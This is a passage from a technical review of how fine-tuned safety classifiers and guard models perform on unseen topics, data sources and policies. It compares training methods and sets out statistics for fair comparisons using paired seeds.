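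The more a new dataset differs from the training data, the worse a fine-tuned classifier does on it. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety judges for long agent transcripts, reports that a judge fine-tuned on the benchmark ASSEBench did well on R-Judge, which has similar transcripts and risks, but much worse on Pre-Ex-Bench. A judge trained on Pre-Ex-Bench gave nearly the same answer to everything in ASSEBench.

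### Leaving out topics within one dataset

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a small guard model that classifies a prompt and marks the words that make it unsafe. LEG is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa-v3, a text encoder, and the model in this experiment has 86 million parameters. Its training loss includes terms for the marked words, so this is not quite plain fine-tuning.

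The training data came from WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts in which each unsafe prompt has a topic label. Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random, removed all examples of them, and retrained the model. The table gives F1 scores on those four topics.

| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
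| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores hardly changed. Islam and Surdeanu infer that the model learned general signs of unsafe intent rather than memorizing each topic's vocabulary. A simpler explanation is that the removed topics resemble topics that stayed in the training data. When disinformation campaigns were removed, WildGuardMix's separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm remained. Cyberattacks and theft of private information also remained, and both overlap with fraud. Requests to reproduce copyrighted text have no similarly close topic in the training data, and they contain few words that sound dangerous.

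The drop for copyright is also larger than it looks. If each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, precision is perfect and F1 depends on recall $R$ alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An F1 of 87.3 then corresponds to a recall of 77%, and an F1 of 62.2 to a recall of 45%, so the model would miss more than half of the copyright violations. A test set without harmless prompts would also not show whether the model had started to flag more prompts of every kind.

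In the same paper, Islam and Surdeanu tested how LEG and a plain fine-tuned model with the same encoder perform on a new source. They trained each model on one of three datasets at a time and tested it on all three. Each cell gives the plain model's F1 and then LEG's, averaged over three training seeds. Bold marks scores where the training and test data come from the same dataset.

| Training data | AEGIS2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
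|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | **87.4 / 86.6** | 75.0 / 75.6 | 57.1 / 67.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.1 / 82.1 | **87.2 / 86.9** | 57.9 / 55.3 |
| ToxicChat | 72.8 / 78.6 | 65.1 / 66.7 | **76.6 / 68.7** |

F1 scores can be compared fairly within a column, where the test set stays the same. Across a row, F1 also changes with the share of harmful prompts in each test set. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate has an F1 of about 86 if half the prompts are harmful, but about 65 if only 7% are. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe.

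On this reading, the plain model scores 6 to 22 points lower when it is trained on another source. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.4 points, so random variation between training runs cannot account for most of these differences. The smallest drop, from training on WildGuardMix and testing on AEGIS2.0, may be an underestimate, because about 10% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts have a near-copy in the WildGuardMix training data, judging by the words they share.

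Training on another source lowers LEG's score on the WildGuardMix test by 11 or 20 points, while the loss from missing topics is at most one point for three of the four. The two experiments are not equivalent, however, because a model trained without the four topics still learns from the rest of WildGuardMix, whereas a model trained on ToxicChat has only a smaller and very different dataset.

### Hate speech datasets with an untrained baseline

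*From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) reports a leave-one-out test that includes the model before training. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which Yang and colleagues also used, on 36 English hate speech datasets with about 650,000 examples, and called the result HIPPO. Nine of the datasets supply 17 test tasks. For each of the nine, they also trained a model on the other 35 datasets. They tested the untrained model with the same prompts they had used for training.

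Most scores below are macro-F1. The last two columns show the change from the untrained model's score, first after full training and then after training with the dataset left out.

| Task | Untrained | Dataset left out | Full training | Gain | Transfer change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval20-C | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 | +27.3 | +26.8 |
| HASOC19-B | 31.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 | +27.3 | +20.8 |
| ToxicSpans | 22.1 | 42.3 | 64.3 | +42.2 | +20.2 |
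| AMI18-A | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | +21.2 | +18.6 |
| HateXplain | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 | +22.7 | +13.3 |
| Jigsaw | 59.2 | 70.1 | 80.7 | +21.5 | +10.9 |
| EDOS-A | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | +17.0 | +9.3 |
| OffensEval20-A | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | +12.0 | +8.0 |
| EDOS-C | 20.2 | 27.6 | 51.8 | +31.6 | +7.4 |
| EDOS-B | 37.9 | 43.4 | 71.2 | +33.3 | +5.5 |
| AMI18-B | 41.6 | 42.1 | 73.4 | +31.8 | +0.5 |
| HASOC19-A | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | +5.2 | −1.2 |
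| ParaDetox | 48.0 | 46.4 | 64.8 | +16.8 | −1.6 |
| HatEval19-B | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 | +46.7 | −4.0 |
| HatEval19-A | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | −1.3 | −5.6 |
| OffensEval20-B | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| HASOC19-C | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 | −10.6 | −19.4 |
| Average | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 | +19.9 | +6.0 |

On average, leaving a dataset out of training lowered the score by 13.9 points compared with full training, but the model still scored 6 points higher than before any training. A study that didn't test the untrained model would have found only the 13.9-point drop.

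Six of the 17 tasks show a transfer loss. On HASOC19-C, OffensEval20-B and HatEval19-A, full training also left the model below its starting point, so the missing dataset cannot be the only reason. HASOC19-C and OffensEval20-B test whether an offensive post is targeted at someone, and 85% or more of the posts are. The training loss weights every post equally, so a model can lower it by favoring the common answer, even though macro-F1 gives both answers the same weight. If the test posts have the same balance, always answering "targeted" on HASOC19-C would score about 46, compared with 44.0 for the model trained without HASOC19.

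HatEval19-B includes the same question, but about half of HatEval19's training posts are targeted. Edman and colleagues suggest that the three datasets may differ in their labeling guidelines or in how their posts were collected. A model that learns from the other two that nearly everything is targeted will apply the same pattern to HatEval19. The loss there is small only because the untrained model scored 33.3, which is the score for always giving the same answer to a balanced question, so the score had little room to fall.

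Training on the same question in another dataset gave little protection against losses. Edman and colleagues mark four tasks that had no equivalent elsewhere in the training data, and the average transfer change on those was +5.6 points. The average was +7.7 points on the eleven tasks with an equivalent, but those tasks included four of the six losses.

The untrained scores are probably too low in places, because Edman and colleagues say they did not optimize the prompt or include the datasets' own definitions. Better prompts could turn some of the smaller gains into losses. Each figure also comes from only one training run. The questions about targets apply only to the offensive posts in a test set, so there may be few examples of the rarer answer.

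Edman and colleagues also tested HIPPO, which was trained only in English, on other languages. It did worse than the untrained model on classification. It also did worse overall on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for particular kinds of hateful and harmless statements, but was nearly perfect on the harmless ones in every language. This suggests that the model had become less likely to flag non-English text. A model trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset roughly matched the untrained one on classification and generally beat it on HateCheck.

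### Is a new topic easier than a new source?

Only Edman and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the same model before training, so their losses are transfer losses in the strict sense. Fomin's comparison with a prompted Llama comes close, since the probe reads the activations of the same model. Islam and Surdeanu's DeBERTa encoder and Condrey's XLM-RoBERTa cannot follow written instructions, so neither study could have included such a baseline. These two studies show how much accuracy depends on having the right training data, but not whether training made anything worse.

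Given that limit, most of the evidence suggests that a new topic from a familiar source is easier than a new source. LEG lost almost no performance on three of the four held-out topics, but usually lost far more when the source changed. MOOD supports the same conclusion and includes a prompted baseline. Its average transfer change was about +42 points on the three kinds of failure where only the response was unusual, and about zero on the four where the prompt was unusual as well.

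The exceptions are large, though. F1 fell 25 points on copyright requests in a familiar source, and accuracy fell 26.5 points on harmful requests when their category was missing from training. In both cases, the training data no longer contained closely related examples. Detection can vary just as much within a category. With one dataset left out at a time, Fomin's probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench, both of which consist of harmful requests.

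HIPPO's results show that the source alone doesn't determine whether performance improves or declines either. When HASOC19 was missing from training, the model improved by 20.8 points at classifying the kind of offense in its posts and lost 19.4 points at identifying whether they were targeted. The posts came from the same source in both cases, but the two tasks differed in whether the labels in the other 35 datasets agreed with HASOC19's.

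None of these experiments varies topic and source independently. Doing so would require at least two datasets that cover the same topics. A researcher could fine-tune a model on some topics from one dataset, then test it on that dataset's remaining topics and on the training topics from the other dataset. This would separately measure how much performance drops when the topic changes and when the source changes. Scoring the model on the same prompts before fine-tuning would show which of those drops are transfer losses.

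## Methods meant to preserve accuracy outside the training data

Martin and Roger reduced transfer losses by training on general instructions after classification training. Feng and colleagues added a detector for unfamiliar input, which caught some previously missed failures. Other methods change the classification training itself by limiting how far the model's activations move, averaging the new weights with the old ones, or training on rewards instead of correct answers. Several of these methods beat plain fine-tuning in published comparisons, but some used data that plain fine-tuning lacked, and others produced models that had learned less of the new task.

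### How a new output layer can distort features

An early explanation of why fine-tuning can hurt on new data came from work on image classifiers. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied models that turn an input into features, the numbers that the last layer reads, and then combine these into a score. Developers usually keep the pretrained features and attach a new output layer with random weights. In the simplest version, a matrix $H$ computes the features of an input $x$, and a vector $v$ of output weights combines them:

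$$f(x) = v^\top H x$$

If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient with respect to $H$ is

$$\big(f(x) - y\big)\, v\, x^\top$$

Each update to $H$ is therefore built from a training input $x$. If a new input $u$ is at right angles to every training input, then $x^\top u = 0$ and the features $Hu$ never change. The output weights $v$, which apply to every input, still change.

An invented example with one feature shows the damage. Let the feature be $h = a x_1 + b x_2$, where $x_1$ marks a familiar harm and $x_2$ a new one. Pretraining has set $a = b = 1$, and the correct score is $h$, so the ideal output weight is 1. The training data contain only the familiar harm, with a target score of 1, and the new output weight $v$ starts near zero. Small gradient steps keep $v^2 - a^2$ constant, here at about −1, and training stops when $va = 1$, which gives $a \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx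 0.79$. The familiar harm now gets the correct score, but the new harm gets 0.79, because $b$ is still 1 and $v$ has adapted to the larger $a$.

The remedy is to train the output layer alone before training the whole model. With $a$ and $b$ frozen, $v$ rises to 1 and the training error disappears, so the features do not change when they are unfrozen. With real data, some error remains, but the later updates to the features are smaller. On ten image datasets with shifted test data, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than training only the output layer on familiar data, but about 7 points less accurate on shifted data. The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

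This explanation best fits classifiers with a new output layer, such as the guard models in MOOD. Martin and Roger's models output 1 or 0 through the pretrained output layer, which gives usable scores from the start, so the early errors should be smaller. Sticking still occurred in those models, so a random output layer can't be the only cause of transfer losses.

### Mixing old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, let fine-tuning run as usual and then averaged the weights from before and after it. If $\theta_0$ are the old weights and $\theta_1$ the new ones, the mixed model has the weights

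$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixed model is the original model at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = 1$. Wortsman and colleagues tested mixing on CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with written descriptions and so needs no classifier training. Mixing raised accuracy on five shifted versions of the ImageNet dataset by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and it also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself.

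With LoRA, which replaces $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, the formula becomes very simple:

$$(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha(W_0 + BA) = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

An operator can try any mixture by scaling the adapter, without further training, and the mixed classifier takes no more compute to run than either original.

Mixing makes sense only if the old weights can already classify, as a prompted language model's can. If the model has a new, random output layer, its developer would have to train that layer first and use the result as $\theta_0$. A tester who picks the $\alpha$ that works best on a novel category has used that category for tuning. It is safer to decide in advance how much in-distribution recall to give up, then use the smallest $\alpha$ that stays within that limit.

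### Fine-tuning a guard model a second time

Companies also fine-tune guard models that have already had classifier training, for example to adapt them to medical or legal conversations. A second round of training can cause two different losses. One is a transfer loss on categories that neither training set contains, measured as before but with the released guard model $f_1$ as the baseline. The other is a loss on the old categories, those in the first training set. If $f_2$ is the model after further training, the change there is

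$$\text{change on old categories} = M(f_2, \text{old}) - M(f_1, \text{old})$$

A negative value indicates forgetting. Developers who still have the old data can test for forgetting and often repair it by mixing some of that data into the new training set. They can't do this for a novel category because they have no examples of it.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues report a severe case of apparent forgetting. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset with no harmful content, then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for words of refusal.

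| Guard model | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Neither refusal nor compliance, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85 | 0 | 15 → 100 |
| WildGuard | 35 | 5 | 65 → 90 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5 | 15 | 90 → 75 |

Each of the 20 prompts is worth 5 points, so LlamaGuard's apparent improvement amounts to two prompts. The keyword test is also a strange way to measure a guard model, whose job is to output a label. A reply of "unsafe" contains no refusal phrase, which is probably why the unmodified LlamaGuard refused only one prompt and gave an ambiguous reply to 18. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains a model to write ordinary answers, so a guard model could stop printing its verdict even if its label probabilities still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

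Granite Guardian's internal measurements suggest a worse failure than forgetting what is harmful. Hossain and colleagues compared activations before and after training using CKA, which is 1 when the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another and 0 when none of that arrangement remains. For Granite Guardian, CKA fell to 0.00, as did the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Hossain and colleagues conclude that guard models store safety in a few directions, which fine-tuning easily destroys. But if the activations no longer differ between prompts, the model has stopped working altogether. That is surprising after about 190 small LoRA updates, and a numerical fault in this one run could also explain the measurements. In the other two models, CKA stayed at 0.83, and harmful and harmless prompts remained fairly well separated.

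Their remedy adds a penalty for moving the activations. For each of several layers $\ell$, they find 32 directions along which a set of harmful and harmless probe prompts differ, and put these in a matrix $U_\ell$. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_\ell \big\| w_\ell \odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell - h_\ell^{0}) \big\|^2$$

where $h_\ell$ and $h_\ell^0$ are the current and original activations on a probe prompt, the weights $w_\ell$ emphasize directions with strong activations, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The factor $\lambda$ grows when the penalty and the task pull the weights in opposite directions. With this method, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the prompts after training. However, the penalty uses 80 safety prompts, some of them repeats, that plain fine-tuning never saw. A fairer comparison would add those prompts, with their labels, to the plain training set.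 Hossain and colleagues also don't give the models' scores on the new task, so the penalty may have worked partly by preventing them from learning it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report much smaller losses in *UNIGUARD*. They presented 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats, such as a user prompt, a conversation and an agent's work log, and fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on the resulting 8,482 labeled examples. On eight older tests of prompts and responses, the model's F1 fell by 0.35 points on average, and no score changed by much more than 1 point.

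| | Hossain and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | 2,000 general instructions | 8,482 safety examples from 1,000 cases |
| Training target | An ordinary answer | Safe or unsafe |
| Weights trained | LoRA adapters | All |
| Learning rate | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Test of old abilities | Refusal words on 20 prompts | F1 on eight benchmarks |

UniGuard's training changed more weights and used a higher learning rate, so the size of the updates is unlikely to explain why it lost less. A better explanation is that UniGuard's examples still trained the model to distinguish safe from unsafe text, while Alpaca's did not. The two studies also used different models and tests, so the comparison is not controlled and this explanation is only plausible.

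Six of the eight tests behind the small drop in F1 come from datasets that supplied UniGuard's training cases. On the other two, F1 fell by 0.3 points on average, which is reassuring, but those tests cover familiar kinds of harm. The small drop also provides little evidence about plain fine-tuning, because UniGuard's training loss has two extra terms. One pulls together the internal representations of the same case in different formats, and the other penalizes misplaced confidence. Pham and colleagues tested a version without these terms only on new formats, where it did much better than the original guard model.

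| Model | Agent logs (ATBench) | Agent logs with a policy (PolicyGuardBench) | Conversations with a policy (DynaBench) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Full method | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The ordinary loss alone produced 32 of the 45 points of improvement, using a new output layer trained together with the rest of the model, which Kumar and colleagues warn against. Part of the gain may come from flagging more logs. The original model's F1 of 4.3 means it caught very few violations, and a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 when half of the items are unsafe. If about half of ATBench's logs are unsafe, the full method's F1 of 66.4 on it is no better than flagging every log. Reporting the false alarm rate next to F1 would show whether the gain comes partly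 from flagging more.

### Reinforcement learning and changed policies

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own instead of being shown the correct one. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Many researchers expect this to disturb other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, because it changes the likelihood of answers the model already gives.

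A small calculation shows why this might be true and what the drawback is. Suppose a classifier gives the correct one-word answer with probability $p = \sigma(z)$. The cross-entropy loss pushes $z$ upward with a gradient of size $1-p$. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the expected reward is $p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. When $p = 0.5$, the two gradients are 0.5 and 0.25. When the model is confidently wrong, with $p = 0.01$, they are 0.99 and 0.0099. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves confident judgments almost unchanged, including those that the new policy is meant to change. Some versions rescale the rewards, which raises the 0.0099 to about 0.10. The calculation is more complicated for models that reason before answering, but they also can't learn from a correct answer that they never produce.

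*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of training on classifiers that judge images against a written policy. Its test, SafeEditBench, pairs unsafe images with edited versions that lack the unsafe detail. People labeled every image under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which forbids even a kiss. Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The table shows the change from the model before this training, calculated from their scores. The scores are F1 except on L1, where only accuracy is possible.

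| Training | Change on the trained policy | Average change on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, L1 | +52.5 | −49.8 |
| Reinforcement, L1 | +2.5 | −1.7 |
| Supervised, L4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Reinforcement, L4 | +4.3 | −0.3 |
| Supervised, L5 | +14.0 | −0.6 |
| Reinforcement, L5 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The evidence for reinforcement learning comes mostly from L1, a policy under which every image is safe. Supervised training on L1 taught the model to answer "safe" to everything, and its F1 on the other policies dropped to zero. Always answering "safe" would also have earned a perfect reward in reinforcement learning, but the model trained that way barely moved toward that answer. Its accuracy on L1 rose from 47.5% to 50%, a difference of three images, since the published L1 accuracies all fit a test of 118 images. It kept its performance on the other policies mainly because it had barely learned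 L1.

Training on L5 gives a more useful comparison, because that policy has both safe and unsafe images. Supervised training gained 14 points on L5, against 2.5 for reinforcement learning, and also did better on three of the other four policies. The results of training on L4 are more favorable to reinforcement learning. The two methods' averages are nearly equal, but the supervised model fell 12 points on L5, offset by a rise of 15 points on L1. It probably became less likely to flag images, which helps under a permissive policy and hurts under a strict one.

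Piao and colleagues also compared their method with QwenGuard-7B, a guard model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on the same dataset. On that dataset's own test, QwenGuard scored 84.6 and the reinforcement-trained model 71.8, up from 57.1 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On UnsafeBench, an image test with different categories, the reinforcement-trained model scored 62.4, compared with 43.6 for QwenGuard and 41.7 for the untrained model. On SafeEditBench, both trained models scored below the untrained model's 48.7, with QwenGuard at 32.8 and the reinforcement-trained model at 45.6. QwenGuard also did worse than guessing on a multiple-choice vision test, partly because it kept writing safety reports when asked for the letter of an answer, the same kind of persistence that Martin and Roger observed.

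This comparison uses equal data, but the models may have started from different base models. If QwenGuard was built on the older Qwen2-VL-7B, which scores 36.7 on SafeEditBench, its loss on that benchmark is 4 points instead of 16. Another result from the same paper shows that supervised training can transfer well when its target changes. Piao and colleagues trained the model on its own captions of unsafe images, with the missing details restored and no verdicts to imitate. Its UnsafeBench score rose from 41.7 to 67.0, a larger increase than with reinforcement learning on verdicts.

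More evidence comes from GuardAdvisor, which labels a request harmful or harmless and explains why. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained it first on labeled examples and then with rewards. The table shows its accuracy at each stage, with $d'$ calculated from the two rates. The $d'$ values are approximate because an answer also needed a consistent explanation to count as correct.

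| Training | Harmless inputs correct (%) | Harmful inputs correct (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.0 | 97.8 | 2.5 |
| Then rewards, one new harmless dataset | 75.2 | 96.0 | 2.4 |
| Then rewards, seven new harmless datasets | 87.5 | 84.3 | 2.2 |
| The same, with balanced categories | 95.1 | 86.0 | 2.7 |

The full procedure cut errors on harmless inputs from 31% to 5%, but errors on harmful inputs rose from 2% to 14%. Discrimination between the two improved only a little, so most of the change looks like the effect of a higher threshold for flagging inputs.

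The reward stage also used harmless datasets that the supervised stage lacked, and Huang and colleagues report no supervised run that included them. Their observations suggest the new data mattered more than the rewards. When the harmless examples in the reward stage resembled the earlier ones, the model earned nearly perfect rewards in training but got worse on harmless test inputs. Huang and colleagues also tested new datasets under a fixed definition of harm, so their results don't show whether the model would follow a changed policy.

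### Varied instructions instead of rewards

Supervised training may look inflexible because the instructions in its training data never change. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tests this explanation on two puzzle tasks. In one, Sokoban, the model pushes boxes onto targets by choosing up, down, left or right. After training, the researchers renamed the four moves in the prompt, for example as 1 to 4.

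The fine-tuned model then solved none of the puzzles. To find out why, Lin and colleagues gave it the new names but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93%. It could still play but didn't follow the new instruction. They then retrained the model using four random words to name the moves in each example, so that it couldn't answer correctly without using the prompt. The table gives the share of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

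| Training | Familiar names | New names, three tests | New names, scored by the old ones | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Supervised, answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Supervised, written reasoning | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Supervised, reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0 | 0.10 |

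Varying the names solved the problem of changed instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required examples with written reasoning. Lin and colleagues also tried holding the weights or the output probabilities close to the original model's. This improved on plain training but helped less than varying the instructions.

The comparison with reinforcement learning has three weaknesses. Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from another model that they had first trained with rewards on the same task, so the best supervised result partly depends on reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning run with Llama-3.1-8B solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles, which suggests that better settings might have helped it. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same tests they reported, which inflates all the figures.

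Even so, the result applies directly to Piao and colleagues' experiment. Each of their supervised models was trained on a single policy, so it could learn the labels without using the policy text. Llama Guard's edited category lists made the text necessary. A similar test for images would train one model with labels and another with rewards, both on several policies that disagree about the same pictures, and then evaluate them on a policy left out of training. This would test adaptation to new rules but not recognition of a new kind of harm, which may be closer to the harder puzzles.

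### What makes the plain baseline fair

A new method can appear better than plain fine-tuning because the plain version was badly trained. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in a related field, detecting text written by language models, in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*. Several papers had introduced specialized detectors and compared them with a 2019 classifier that had not been trained on the new data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an ordinary text encoder, on each benchmark's own training set with the standard cross-entropy loss.

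| Test | Measure | Published detector | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews written by GPT-4o | Recall at 0.1% false positives | 63.5% | 100.0% |
| FAID, familiar subjects | Accuracy | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| FAID, new subject | Accuracy | 62.8% | 72.7% |
| MAGE, familiar sources | AUROC | 0.990 | 0.982 |

The plain model roughly matched the published detectors on familiar data, though it did slightly worse on FAID and MAGE. It did much better on peer reviews, but that comparison was uneven because the other method has no trainable weights and used the same data only to set its thresholds.

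The plain model did poorly on new subjects. When Shen and colleagues left one of MAGE's ten subject areas out of training at a time, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 0.588 on the omitted areas, compared with 0.801 on familiar sources. AUROC fell only from 0.982 to 0.934. The model gave 60% of the human-written texts from new areas a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. Because there was no untrained baseline, these figures show a generalization gap but do not establish a transfer loss.

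The most important condition for a fair comparison is that both methods use the same data. The FAID detector can look up stored examples, so Shen and colleagues gave the plain model a comparable advantage by training it further on a small labeled set from the new subject. This raised the plain model's accuracy on that subject from 72.7% to 91.5%. A method that uses even a few examples from the target area should therefore be compared with a plain model fine-tuned on those same examples.

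Shen and colleagues' own remedy doesn't fully meet this standard. They prepared a second detector to adapt quickly and gave it 10 human and 10 machine-written texts from the new area, which raised recall on MAGE from 0.588 to 0.625. The plain model in that comparison had none of these texts. Mixing the two detectors' outputs raised recall to 0.690:

$$\hat p = w\,p_{\text{plain}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{adapted}}, \qquad w = 2\,\lvert p_{\text{plain}} - 0.5\rvert$$

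Unlike weight interpolation, this method requires running both models on every text. Shen and colleagues chose this formula because, of those they tried, it worked best on the tests they reported, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

The plain baseline also needs its own learning rate, because the best rate can differ between loss functions, as it did between Martin and Roger's data mixes. Pham and colleagues list a single set of training settings for UniGuard, so the version with only the classification loss probably ran at a rate chosen for the full method. A fair test would try the same number of rates for both versions and choose each version's rate using validation data from familiar sources.

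The stopping rule matters because performance on new instructions can collapse while in-distribution scores still look good. In Lin and colleagues' replication of ordinary supervised training, success with renamed moves typically rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. Stopping one method early and training the other to the end would therefore favor the first. Both methods should stop by the same rule, based on in-distribution validation data. When they learn at very different speeds, as in Piao and colleagues' experiment, it also helps to save checkpoints throughout training and compare how transfer changes at equal in-distribution gain. In that experiment, a supervised model that had gained only 2.5 points on L5 might have lost nothing on the other policies.

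## What repeating training with paired seeds can show

Two classifiers trained in the same way on the same data can do equally well on familiar text and very differently on new text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On familiar kinds of sentence, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

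If chance can change performance on new data this much, one run of plain fine-tuning and one run of a rival method are weak evidence about which method transfers better. Running each method with several training seeds measures this variation, and using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed. Pairing by seed helps much less when comparing fine-tuning with a prompted baseline, which has no training run to pair with.

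### What a seed controls

A training program takes its random choices from a generator that starts from the seed, so the same seed normally produces the same choices. In classifier training, these can include

- which examples go into the training, validation and test sets
- the order in which the model sees the training examples
- the starting values of new weights, such as a new output layer or LoRA's matrix $A$
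- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- random changes to the examples, such as shuffled category numbers in Llama Guard's prompts
- any random search for a good learning rate or other settings

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of randomness separately, changing each one 200 times while holding the others fixed. They did this on five tasks, two of which involved fine-tuning BERT. Resampling the data caused the most variation. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the examples. A study that repeats training on one fixed split of the data therefore probably leaves out the largest source of variation.

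Some variation remains even when every seed is fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and software versions, and they could not make one of their five tasks exactly reproducible.

Giving two methods the same seed also doesn't guarantee the same random choices. If each run uses a single random number generator and one method has an extra layer to initialize, the extra draws shift all the later ones, so the two runs may process the training examples in different orders. Using separate seeds for the data split, the starting weights and the order of examples avoids this problem.

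### The variance of a paired difference

Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the scores of two methods trained under seed $i$, and let $D_i = A_i - B_i$. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance equals the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D_i) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Averaging over $n$ independent seeds divides this by $n$:

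$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

If the two methods use different seeds, their scores are independent and the last term disappears. If both methods have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the paired variance is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to a fifth of its value with different seeds. Without pairing, that reduction would take five times as many runs. A correlation of zero leaves the variance unchanged, and a correlation of −0.5 increases it by half.

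Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend pairing, but they mistakenly give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$. The variances add, so the correct value is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$. The standard deviation of a paired difference never exceeds $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$, whatever the correlation, so staying below that limit doesn't show that pairing helps.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, derives the formula above and tests it in an economic simulation. A simulated government learned a tax policy for 100 households, either with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds. When the government's goal combined output with equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paired 95% interval for this change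 was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Matching the paired precision would have taken more than 20 times as many independent runs.

But pairing has a disadvantage when there are few seeds. If the correlation is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but can widen the usual confidence interval, contrary to Sharma's conclusion that it loses nothing. This is because the interval also has to allow for uncertainty in the estimated standard deviation. With $n$ seeds per method, a paired analysis estimates it from $n$ differences, while an unpaired one can use all $2n$ scores. The table shows the resulting multipliers for a 95% interval, assuming that both methods vary equally.

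| Seeds per method | Multiplier, unpaired | Multiplier, paired | Correlation above which pairing narrows the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.06 |

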